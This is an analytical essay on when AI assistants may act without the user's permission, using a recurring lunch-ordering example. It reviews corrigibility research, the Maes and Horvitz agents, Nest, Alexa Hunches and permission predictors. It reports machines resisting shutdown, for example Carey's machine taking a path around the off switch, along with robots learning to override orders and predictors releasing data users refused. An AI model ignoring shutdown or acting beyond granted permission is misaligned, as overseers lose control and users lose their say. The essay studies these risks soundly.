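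Repeated choices make the assistant more certain about U, as in the Boltzmann calculation for the ten orders. Suppose its initial belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each Friday, it gets one reading of U with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and the readings average 1.

| Fridays observed | Standard deviation of the belief | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
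| 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.000036 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.000002 |

In the original game, asking doesn't lower utility, so any positive V is reason enough to ask. If a question instead lowers her utility by 0.005, half a percent of what the lunch is worth, the assistant asks only on the first three Fridays. By the fourth, it is about 98% sure that she wants the noodles. After ten Fridays, the loss from asking is more than a hundred times the value of her answer.

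The assistant asked on those three Fridays because she had information it lacked. The formula includes neither her right to decide nor w, the effect that the previous section assigned to an unrequested order. In the game, she gets U whether the robot acts at once or waits for her approval, which amounts to setting w to zero.

The assistant has a further reason not to ask if the user makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. By waiting for her decision, the robot gains σ² times a measure of how closely her decisions follow U, and loses |μ| times the probability that she overrules its best guess. As the robot grows more certain of U, the gain shrinks faster than the loss. Their example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same reasoning can apply to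 an adult choosing lunch. If she dismisses the question by accident one time in a hundred, she loses about 0.01 on average by being asked. Once the standard deviation of the assistant's belief is 0.25, that loss is more than five thousand times the value of her answer, so the assistant shouldn't ask even if the question itself is no bother to her.

A designer can't solve this by making the assistant permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that some uncertainty is necessary when the person is imperfectly rational, because the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

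Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept that an optimal assistant will sometimes act without asking when asking has a downside, and they think people would often want this. A household robot that asked whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion would, they say, be safe but almost useless. They would prefer a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its confidence is justified.

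That proviso is hard to guarantee. In their example, an assistant is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream, so when she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she can't admit her plain tastes. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a related objection to making obedience depend on uncertainty. If a machine defers only because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it would do better to learn that by watching them, and then it would have no reason to defer. Gleave answers that this may be fine if the machine has learned their preferences perfectly. In the lunch example, that means it must also have learned how the user feels about lunches she didn't order.

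### Learning from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot's obedience changes as it learns over many rounds. In each round, a simulated person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot either complies or does something else. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows how it works. The robot learns about the reward only from her orders, which are sometimes poor. The main experiments used ten possible actions, each with ten features, and the reward was a weighted sum of those features.

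The researchers measured how often the robot followed the person's orders and how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeyed. They proved that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of her preferences earns more than an obedient one, which it can do only by sometimes disobeying. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gained by overriding her, though it took longer to learn.

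These results assume that the robot's model is right. When the model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could earn less reward than a robot that always obeyed. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. A mistake about how erratic the person was did less harm. It didn't change the actions of a robot that used the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that makes the person's orders most probable. It could change the actions of a robot that averaged over all possible preferences, although that robot performs better when its model is correct.

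Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to notice missing features. A robot using maximum likelihood should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because almost any single order is best under some set of preferences. Their robot therefore obeyed for the first ten rounds and checked how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If it would often have chosen a different action, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

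The lunch assistant's model also lacks a feature, namely who initiated the order. The check wouldn't catch this, because it works when a missing feature makes some of the person's orders look senseless, and an order for noodles makes sense under a model in which she likes noodles. The person in the experiment also gave an order in every round, so the robot never had to decide what to do without one. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. On the eleventh Friday, an obedient robot would have no order to follow, so it would leave the lunch alone.

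### Preferences that never settle

One way to keep the assistant asking is to have it assume her preferences change, as in the earlier calculation where her ranking of the two dishes could flip. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) takes a step toward this by letting the person's private state differ from round to round, whereas the original game fixed it at the start.

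In a variant of the lunch example, U takes a random step each week, with everything else as before and the mean still at 1. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.25, the assistant's uncertainty before each Friday levels off at about 0.53. Her answer is then worth about 0.006, more than the 0.005 lost by asking, so the assistant keeps asking indefinitely. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the uncertainty levels off at 0.32, her answer is worth about 0.0001, and the assistant stops asking.

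The designer chooses the size of the steps, perhaps with little evidence, and this choice determines whether the assistant will ever order without asking. If the designer picks a large value to be safe, the assistant discards good evidence and keeps questioning a user whose tastes haven't changed in years. An honest estimate may show that her tastes are very steady, in which case the assistant stops asking her after a few Fridays, and she would lose her say sooner than users with less settled habits.

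The 2026 paper doesn't remove this difficulty, because it measures success by comparing the total reward the person and assistant collect with a fraction of what the best fixed pair of strategies could have earned. By this measure, an assistant that asks first and one that doesn't are equally successful if they earn the same reward.

### More hypotheses

Milli and colleagues' finding about extra features suggests giving the assistant a richer model of what the user might care about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly a machine can behave when its model leaves out the truth. In his example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine assign the action a value of either 2 or 54. The machine then always takes the action, even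 when ordered to shut down, because going ahead is better under both values it considers possible. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and the action is worth −50, so the person loses 50. These losses lower her average by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the machine whatever she tells it to do.

The lunch assistant's model leaves out the possibility that w is not zero. Once w is included, the assistant compares the value of asking, E[max(U, 0)] minus a penalty for the question, with the value of ordering, E[U] + w. It asks whenever V is greater than the penalty plus w. If it expects w to be −0.1, it keeps asking even when V is almost zero, which uncertainty about noodles alone would not make it do.

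However, the designer has to think of that variable. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a far larger set of hypotheses than earlier work. It helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. In simulation, the builder needed about 179 actions with the assistant and 245 without it. Human participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

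These results answer an old complaint that assistance games work only in toy problems. They don't show that considering many possible goals protects the user's say in what gets done. A correct block earns one point whoever places it, so none of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals includes a person's wish to build the roof herself. The assistant can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, but it can't ask questions, so it learns from corrections instead. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and broke the other extra blocks. This way of helping is attractive when the user can correct a mistake by breaking one block, but an unwanted lunch costs money and may be impossible to return.

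Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct blocks, to make it more active. They warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the person from acting so it could act in her place.

A wider model also takes more data to learn and more computing power to use. Once w is in the model, the assistant can learn about it. If she reacts happily to a few unrequested lunches, the assistant's estimate of w rises above zero and it once again stops asking.

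### Permission as a constraint

The remaining repair takes permission out of the estimate, as the ledger in Tang and colleagues' scheme does. The assistant still predicts what she wants, but it chooses the best action from a permitted set P:

choose a in P to maximise E[R(a)].

P contains whatever she has permitted, along with asking her and doing nothing. On the eleventh Friday it doesn't contain placing the order.

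A penalty for acting without permission, such as a negative w, gives the same result in most weeks but fails when she can't be reached. Suppose she is in a meeting, the restaurant is about to close, and w is −0.5. A lunch worth 1 to her is still worth 0.5 if the assistant orders it unasked, so an assistant that maximises reward orders it. A high enough estimate of the benefit outweighs any finite penalty, even if the estimate is wrong. Under the constraint, she goes without lunch, although she would probably have been glad of it.

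Carey tested a constraint of this kind by adding a fixed rule that the faulty machine must shut down when the person orders it to. The person could then limit the damage from the sign error, and the expected value of the game rose to 0.9. But when Carey gave the machine a path around the point where the person could press the shutdown button, it took that path because it expected the person to sometimes press the button by mistake. A rule that covers only one action leaves the machine with a reason to find another that has the same effect. A lunch assistant whose rule covers only orders might sign the user up for a weekly subscription.

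Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to close such gaps by splitting the machine's objective into five parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and doing its task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. Nayebi proves that the machine defers exactly as intended in a single-round off-switch game. Over many steps, when the machine has learned the parts imperfectly, he proves only an upper limit on the probability of a violation. An assistant that has to learn what counts as her permission would have only this weaker guarantee, since it might mistake "sounds good" for a standing order.

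Always asking can also lead to worse results when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code is written for either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system she has. The old code does little harm on the new system, but the new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always waits for approval without telling her which code it has, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and waits for approval only when it has the new code, the average is 1.75. In the original off-switch game, the assistant would wait every time under these conditions, because the user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

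If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she approves only the code that will work on her system, and the average payoff rises to 2, better than under either of the other policies. Garber and colleagues proved in general that always waiting is optimal when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But when the assistant can send only a few possible messages, adding one more can make it optimal to ask less. For the lunch, a question that includes the price and delivery time is safer than just "Noodles?"

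Asking every Friday for a year would lose the user 0.26 in total, at 0.005 a question, or about a quarter of the value of one lunch. The constraint is therefore a small burden for this one habit, but it becomes a large one when the same assistant also handles her calendar, messages and files. But the constraint also gives the assistant a reason to ask whether it may order noodles every Friday until she says otherwise. An assistant that relies on expected value alone has no reason to ask this, because by the fourth Friday it orders without asking.

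If she says yes, the assistant can use V to decide when to check with her before using the permission. Suppose a calendar entry suggests she may be fasting, and the assistant's belief about U changes to a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Her answer is then worth about 0.31, roughly sixty times the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask before ordering even though she has already allowed it to order.

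## Assistants and home devices that acted once confident

Programs that learn a user's habits and act on them are more than thirty years old. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by Pattie Maes, describes agents that she and her students at MIT built in 1993 and 1994 to sort email and schedule meetings. Maes objected that ordinary software "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events" (quoted in *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes). She wanted programs that could also start tasks themselves once they knew enough about the user.

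### Tell-me and do-it thresholds

Her agents learned by watching the user, a method that course notes from the University of Waterloo call *memory-based learning*. Each time the user acted, the agent stored the action with the features of the situation. For a mail message, these might be the sender, the subject and whether it came from a mailing list. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored situations and predicted that the user would do the same thing again. It also calculated a confidence level for the prediction.

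Suppose the agent looks at the five most similar messages, of which she filed four and deleted one. If each counts equally, the agent predicts with 0.8 confidence that she will file the new one. If the deleted message is a much closer match and counts double, the confidence drops to 0.67. With only one stored message, a vote like this gives full confidence, so a sensible designer also makes confidence depend on the number of cases.

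Two thresholds determined what the agent did with a prediction. Below the *tell-me* threshold, it did nothing. Between the tell-me threshold and the higher *do-it* threshold, it suggested the action and waited for her answer. Above the do-it threshold, it acted. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would suggest an action for the message in the example.

In Maes's design, the user set both thresholds. A user who sets the do-it threshold for filing at 0.9 gives the agent standing permission to file messages without asking, on the condition that its confidence is at least 0.9. That permission doesn't cover filing at a confidence of 0.85. If the vendor sets the threshold at 0.9 before selling the program, the agent files the same messages with the same accuracy, but the user hasn't agreed to it. If she accepts the vendor's figure when she installs the program, her acceptance gives permission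 only for what the installation screen told her about.

Even a threshold she set herself gives the agent permission that grows without any further decision from her. In the first week, the agent has few stored cases, and hardly any message reaches 0.9. A year later, most of her mail may reach it, though she may have picked the number with the first week's messages in mind. The Waterloo notes mention that users could look through what the agent had learned and tell it to forget something, both of which help here. She could also set a different threshold for each kind of action, since she would presumably want the agent to be surer before deleting a message than before filing one.

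### How sure LookOut had to be

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, showed how to calculate the confidence threshold at which an assistant should act. A user who simply sets it at 0.9 is probably guessing. Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked with Outlook's mail and calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. Its classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

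Horvitz's calculation starts with the utilities of four outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A is the program's action, and G is the user's goal, which here is to schedule something.

| | She has the goal | She doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| The program does nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utilities are

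acting: p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

doing nothing: p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

Let B be what she gains from a right action, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and L what she loses from a wrong one, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when p is above the threshold

p* = L / (B + L).

If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, as might be the case with opening an unwanted calendar window, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.8. If it does 99 times as much harm, as a message to the wrong client might, the threshold is 0.99.

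The lunch user's ten orders would pass the lower threshold but not the higher one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to forecast from repetition, something that has happened n times out of n will happen again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten noodle Fridays, that is 11/12, or about 0.92. The forecast first exceeds 0.8 after four Fridays and 0.99 after 99 of them, nearly two years. A stricter threshold therefore delays the unrequested order but doesn't prevent it, and the additional Fridays don't give the assistant any more permission to place it.

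The threshold also moves with her circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when she is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to take a wanted one is worse when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. This is reasonable for a calendar window, but it means the program acts on weaker evidence of what she wants when she is rushed, even though being in a hurry doesn't give it permission.

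Horvitz treats asking the user as a third option, besides acting and doing nothing, with its own utilities. In his model she either has a goal or doesn't, whereas in the off-switch game the value of her answer comes from uncertainty about how much she wants something. Suppose p is the probability that she has the goal. Acting gains 1 if she has it and loses 4 if she doesn't, and asking lowers the payoff by c whatever she answers. Relative to doing nothing, asking is worth p − c and acting is worth 5p − 4. The program should therefore ask when p is above c, and act without asking only when p is above 1 − c/4.

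| Cost of a question | Ask above | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 or more | never | 0.80 |

When the penalty for asking her a question is small, the program's threshold for acting rises from 0.8 to 0.975. As she grows tired of questions, the penalty rises and the threshold falls again. If the program counts approval fatigue only as a penalty, it therefore acts on weaker evidence as she tires.

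In every row, p is the probability that she has the goal. LookOut learned p from her own behaviour, storing a message as relevant if she opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. Even a p of 1 would mean only that she was certain to open the calendar herself. In a patent application that Horvitz filed in April 1999, the method selects between an automatic action and a suggested action that needs the user's approval. Whether the program needs her approval is then a result of the calculation, rather than an input to it, as it is when permission is a constraint, as in the previous section.

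LookOut itself gave its users little to object to. They could replace its default utilities or set the two thresholds directly, as Maes's users did. They could also run it in a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon but could display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted. A cautious user could watch the check marks for a week before deciding whether to turn on the automatic mode, so she would know much better what she was agreeing to.

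LookOut's actions were also mild. It filled in an appointment and left the user to correct and save it. If it couldn't find a date in the message, it showed her the likely week. Horvitz recommended that an unsure program do less, but do it correctly. In the terms of Oh and colleagues, LookOut mostly prepared things and seldom executed them. Horvitz's rule suits that work, because a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and the user still makes the final decision, but it is much less suitable for an order that spends her money. LookOut was a prototype, and Microsoft's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes it as an early exploration.

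### The Nest thermostat

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a schedule from about a week of the owner's manual adjustments and kept revising it as the owner made more. Another feature, Auto-Away, changed the temperature when the device had sensed no movement for about two hours. Owners could edit the schedule or turn either feature off.

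A later patent, *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (Astier, Fadell and colleagues, 2016), describes the step from a single instruction to a lasting rule. It starts from an "immediate-control input", which is someone's request for a different temperature now.

Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a diary for three weeks, noting comings and goings, temperature changes and reactions to the device. Most participants liked the Nest overall, especially its design and phone app, but they liked its learning feature less. Nine said the feature remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the feature didn't work well.

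One man was pleased with his Nest in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so he had turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat added the lower settings to its schedule. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he told the researchers. The Nest recorded only the temperature and the time, so it couldn't distinguish the visit from a new routine.

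This mistake differs from the unrequested lunch. The man had bought a thermostat that promised to learn, and he had left the learning on, so he had arguably given it standing permission to change the temperature. A thermostat also has to keep the house at some temperature, whereas an assistant can choose not to order lunch. The problem was scope, because he had agreed to let the device learn his routine and it also learned the exceptions to it.

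Some owners changed their own behaviour to control what the Nest learned. One adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and the Nest produced a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Like the person in the paperclip game, these owners chose their actions partly to teach the machine. But they couldn't turn up the heat without also teaching it, because every adjustment counted towards the schedule. An adjustment that someone makes or avoids for this reason is weaker evidence of what temperature they like.

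Turning a feature off caused its own problems. One participant was working at home when the house grew hot because Auto-Away had registered it as empty, so he turned the feature off. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted his decision but still didn't trust Auto-Away enough to turn it back on. Neither withdrawing the whole permission nor leaving it in place suited him.

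Another participant noticed that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fall to six or seven hours, though the weather may explain part of the drop. He said he didn't mind being less comfortable because it was his "conscious decision". One remark isn't much evidence, but it suggests that he judged the same temperature differently depending on who had chosen it. That difference is the quantity w, which no record of past settings would contain.

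The sample was small and unusual. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men, and participants tended to be technically skilled and fairly affluent. The proportions therefore don't carry over to other households. They also don't describe the models on sale today, because the researchers studied the original Nest. Many participants couldn't tell how the device interpreted what they did, even though they enjoyed new technology and wanted the learning to work. Less interested users would probably have found it harder.

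Yang and Newman proposed *exception flagging*, in which the thermostat learns from every adjustment except those the user marks as exceptional. This would have helped the man with the visiting daughter if he had remembered to use it. The researchers doubt that people can always tell at the time that an adjustment is an exception, and they don't know when it would be best to ask afterwards. The user also has to remember to mark each exception, or it becomes part of the schedule.

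The thermostat could instead treat every adjustment as temporary unless she taps "every evening". She would then state the scope herself, but she would also be programming the thermostat by hand, the chore the Nest was meant to remove. As a compromise, a thermostat with a tell-me threshold could propose the new setting in one line after several similar evenings and change the schedule only if she accepts. It would not propose a change on the first night of the daughter's visit.

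### Alexa Hunches

In 2018, Amazon launched Hunches, a feature that let its voice assistant Alexa offer suggestions, such as turning off a light that was still on at night, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa enters the "age of self"*. In September 2020, Grossman (2020) told device makers in *Coming Soon* that customers would soon be able to choose to have Alexa act without being asked. By December, Grossman (2020) had announced in *Now Available* that this option was available for lights, plugs, switches, thermostats and water heaters. Alexa could now turn off a light or adjust the heating when it inferred that people were asleep or away.

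Amazon turns on Alexa's Hunches suggestions by default, and users can turn Hunches off in the app or by saying "Disable Hunches", according to its undated help page *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Alexa can take automatic actions only after the user selects "Set Up Hunches" in the app's Hunches settings and completes the setup (Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*). For thermostats, the user turns on a sleep or away temperature in the individual thermostat's settings (Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*).

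This setup comes close to an explicit standing permission. The user chooses the kinds of devices Alexa may control, and she knows that it will do so when it infers she is asleep or out. The permission lasts until she changes the setting, and she can withdraw it for lights while keeping it for plugs. If Alexa turns off the wrong light, she can turn it back on. The setting doesn't prevent such mistakes, because Alexa acts on a *hunch* that she is asleep and may be wrong if she is reading quietly in bed.

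Grossman also reports that if a user turns on the schedule in a Honeywell Home thermostat made by Resideo, Alexa's automatic control of that thermostat switches off, and the app warns her that it will. Her explicit schedule takes priority over Alexa's hunches, however well they predict the temperature she likes. The Nest, by contrast, kept revising the same schedule that its owners edited.

Amazon Science's *The science behind Hunches* describes a neural network that draws on a device's past use, its name and the devices grouped with it to predict whether the device will be on or off. That prediction doesn't determine whether Alexa should act, so a second model estimates whether the user would accept a particular hunch. This estimate is closer to permission than Horvitz's p, because it concerns the user's response to an offer and not just their goal. But a high estimate still isn't acceptance,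 and Amazon didn't let it replace the setup in the app. Someone who accepts the offer to turn off the kitchen light ten nights running has given permission ten times, each for one night, and Alexa will presumably offer again on the eleventh.

The same article reports that Alexa began one in four smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes Routines, which customers can set up themselves. It therefore combines actions the owner programmed, such as turning on a light at seven every evening, with actions based on a model's inference, such as turning off a light because it inferred that she had left.

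Alexa's automatic grouping, by contrast, is on by default, though the user can turn it off. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?* explains that Alexa adds devices to groups based on their names or on how the customer typically uses them together. Grouping doesn't switch anything on or off, but this default can widen the scope of the user's later commands. In an example from Amazon Science, a device called "Plug 1" follows the same pattern as the living-room lights, so Alexa may infer that it is in the living room. If the plug powers an aquarium pump and Alexa adds it to the living-room group, the pump will also stop when the user next says "turn off the living room".

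Amazon also offers Alexa+, a newer version of the assistant that uses generative AI. Amazon says its shopping service can build a customer's basket and automate routine purchases based on "personalized insights". The Hunches settings would be a poor model for permission to make these purchases. "Lights" adequately describes what Alexa may turn off, because a house has a limited number of lights and a mistake takes only a moment to fix, but "routine purchases" would not specify the product, the price, the quantity or how often Alexa may buy it.

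### Personalised defaults

In *Choosing Not to Choose* and related work, Sunstein argues generally for using past choices in this way. A single default suits some people badly, and making everyone choose burdens those who would rather not. A default based on each person's past choices should fit that person well and take little effort. People can still change their defaults, so in his view this approach respects their freedom while sparing them the decision.

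The argument for personalised defaults works best when she has already begun something. A travel site that fills in her usual airport saves her a few seconds, and she buys nothing until she has seen the airport and paid. The eleventh lunch is also a personalised default, but the purchase goes through even if she overlooks it.

Sunstein also recognises the main objection, that a default based on past choices can keep a person's tastes from changing. When the user orders for herself, she sees the menu and occasionally tries something new. Suppose she would pick a different dish on one Friday in twenty. Over a year of Fridays, there is a 93% chance that she would do so at least once, and she might find something she likes better. If the noodles arrive by default and she never opens the menu, she loses those chances. Any one of the unrequested lunches may be what she would have ordered that day,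 but she may still be worse off over the year.

The default can also distort the record used to make the forecast. If the assistant counts its own orders as her choices, 89 unrequested lunches after her original ten make the record 99 out of 99. Laplace's rule then gives a forecast above 0.99, although she chose only ten of the lunches. Not canceling the others is some evidence that she didn't mind them, but it is weaker evidence than an order, especially if she never opened the notifications.

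Defenders of personalised defaults can answer that not every choice is worth learning from. Someone who doesn't think about lunch may have more attention for her work or her children, and nobody objects that a standing order for milk holds back her development. This seems right for users who want their lunches handled, but habit makes those users hard to identify. An assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.8 could start ordering for a user who mostly repeats last week's lunch, because her orders are easier to predict, and not for one who decides afresh, even though the first user may have the most to gain from looking at the menu again.

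An assistant can reduce both problems without giving up the default. It can keep its own orders separate from the lunch user's, so that they don't raise its confidence, and show her the menu every couple of months before it orders. It can also let the arrangement lapse after a season unless she renews it. These measures give her regular chances to reconsider, but someone still has to decide to start the default. Maes's users did so by setting a threshold and Alexa's by completing a setup, but the lunch user has done neither.

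## Predicting permission decisions from past ones

The lunch user's record contains ten orders but no answers about permission. An assistant could collect such answers by asking her, before each action, whether it may go ahead and whether it must ask again next time. It could then try to predict her next answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor for permission to pass personal data to other software, as an agent does when it books a flight or files a tax return.

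Wu and colleagues argue that when people use agents, software has to make many of the permission decisions for them. A phone app uses a handful of protected resources, such as location and contacts, and its developer can list them before anyone installs it. An agent works out what it needs as it goes along. To book a flight, it may need the user's name, date of birth, travel dates and card details, and the booking tool may also require a passport number. The user can't approve the list in advance because nobody knows it yet. If the agent asks about every item, it interrupts her constantly, and *Let the Agent Do It?* found that fatigue affects how closely people watch an agent.

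This argument shows that asking users about everything doesn't work, but prediction is only one remedy. Users can also write rules in advance, and agents can share less data, because outside tools often collect more than they need, as Wu and colleagues note.

From version 6.0, Android asked users the first time an app requested access to something such as their location, and applied the answer from then on, so a single yes became a standing permission. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) asked 131 people about real data requests on their phones over several weeks. For the median user, Android's rule gave the right answer 84.6% of the time. Among users who neither allowed nor refused nearly everything, it was right only 64.5% of the time. A predictor trained on past answers reached 96.8% after 12 questions, and the researchers meant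 it to ask the user whenever its confidence was low. They thought wrongly releasing data was probably worse than wrongly withholding it, because a user can release data later but can't take it back.

### Two kinds of yes

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded two for invalid responses. The participants imagined training a future personal assistant. In five questions, they picked the tools or data it should use for a request. In another 20, they decided whether it could share particular pieces of data. Five of those 20 included data the assistant didn't need, and all 20 carried a warning that this might happen.

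For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers: "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "no, never share". These answers record both whether participants approved and whether they wanted to be asked again, while most permission logs record only whether the user approved.

The researchers had decided beforehand which data each request required, and they compared this with what participants thought it required.

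| Data | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Refuse, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, and participant thought so | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Needed, but participant thought not | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Not needed, but participant thought so | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Not needed, and participant thought not | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

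When the assistant needed the data and the participant agreed that it did, 88.9% of the answers were yes, so a record of only whether the data was shared would show little disagreement. But 47% of those yeses gave standing permission and 53% gave permission once, so predicting from a yes alone whether someone wants to be asked again is little better than tossing a coin.

The figures pool many people and many requests, so they don't give the odds for one person who has said yes ten times. The survey may also overstate how much people want to be asked. Choosing "ask me next time" meant no extra work, because no assistant would ask again. Someone who faced the same prompt every Friday might switch to "always" by the third week. But choosing "always" had no consequences either, since no real data left anyone's account.

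Suppose the lunch assistant had offered her these four answers every week, and she had chosen "yes, but ask me next time" on all ten Fridays. Her orders would be the same, but the record would also show that she had explicitly limited each approval to one day. If the assistant saved only the word "approved", it would lose her request to be asked again, which is the part of each answer that matters most on the eleventh Friday.

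When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed certain data, they shared it in about 78% of cases, and in 30.2% they told the assistant to always share it. Such a standing permission is based on a mistake, which the participant would have another chance to notice if the assistant asked again. After "always", it won't ask, and a predictor that learns from the answer may extend the mistake to other requests.

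How often people gave standing permission depended heavily on the subject. They chose "always" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests and 22.2% in financial ones, and "never" for 2.9% and 16.9%. Answers also varied within a subject. For travel, participants let the assistant always share data with a calendar in 43.9% of cases, but with a cloud drive in only 17.8%, where the requests involved documents such as passport scans and visa records. An assistant that concluded from a user's calendar answers that it could handle all her travel data would wrongly extend that permission to her passport.

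### How the predictor learns from other people

Wu and colleagues combined two methods. One is *collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend products. It predicts a person's answers from those of people who have answered similarly. Their version builds a graph in which each user and each data request is a point, with links for the known answers. It gives every point a list of numbers and repeatedly averages each list with those of the points it is linked to, so that users with similar answers end up with similar lists. To predict an answer, it multiplies the user's list by the request's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If the total is above a set threshold, it predicts "share".

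The method can't handle types of data that no user has answered questions about. For those, the researchers used *in-context learning*, in which a language model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the user's age group, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier permission answers. The model returned a decision and a confidence score.

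The combined predictor adds the filter's most confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as further examples. One example might be that a user's decision on sharing her social security number is "deny" for a request to retrieve last year's tax details. She may never have made that decision, because the filter inferred it from other people's decisions. The language model tended to follow these examples even when they were wrong, so a stranger's willingness to share could lead the assistant to release her data.

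For training and testing, the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 in all from 181 people. They split the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from the other four. The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the filter and 84.4% for the language model alone. Applying its error rates to the two kinds of answer gives these approximate counts:

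| Participant's answer | Predictor shares | Predictor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Always share (5,244) | 4,470 | 775 |
| Never share (2,319) | 350 | 1,970 |

The predictor would therefore have released data in about 350 cases where the participant had said "never", or 15.2% of the refusals. It had no access to those refusals, and it would have none in real use either. An assistant that predicts a yes doesn't ask, so the user has no chance to refuse and may not learn that the data was released.

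Horvitz's rule gives one way to weigh these errors. The predictor makes nearly 13 correct disclosures for each wrong one, so it is better on average than sharing nothing only if a wrong disclosure does less than about 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems likely for a favourite film and doubtful for a social security number. The predictor was more restrictive with some sensitive data. It withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where the participant had allowed sharing, which would make a shopping assistant nearly useless. But for employment details and travel history, it shared 28.6% of what participants had refused to share.

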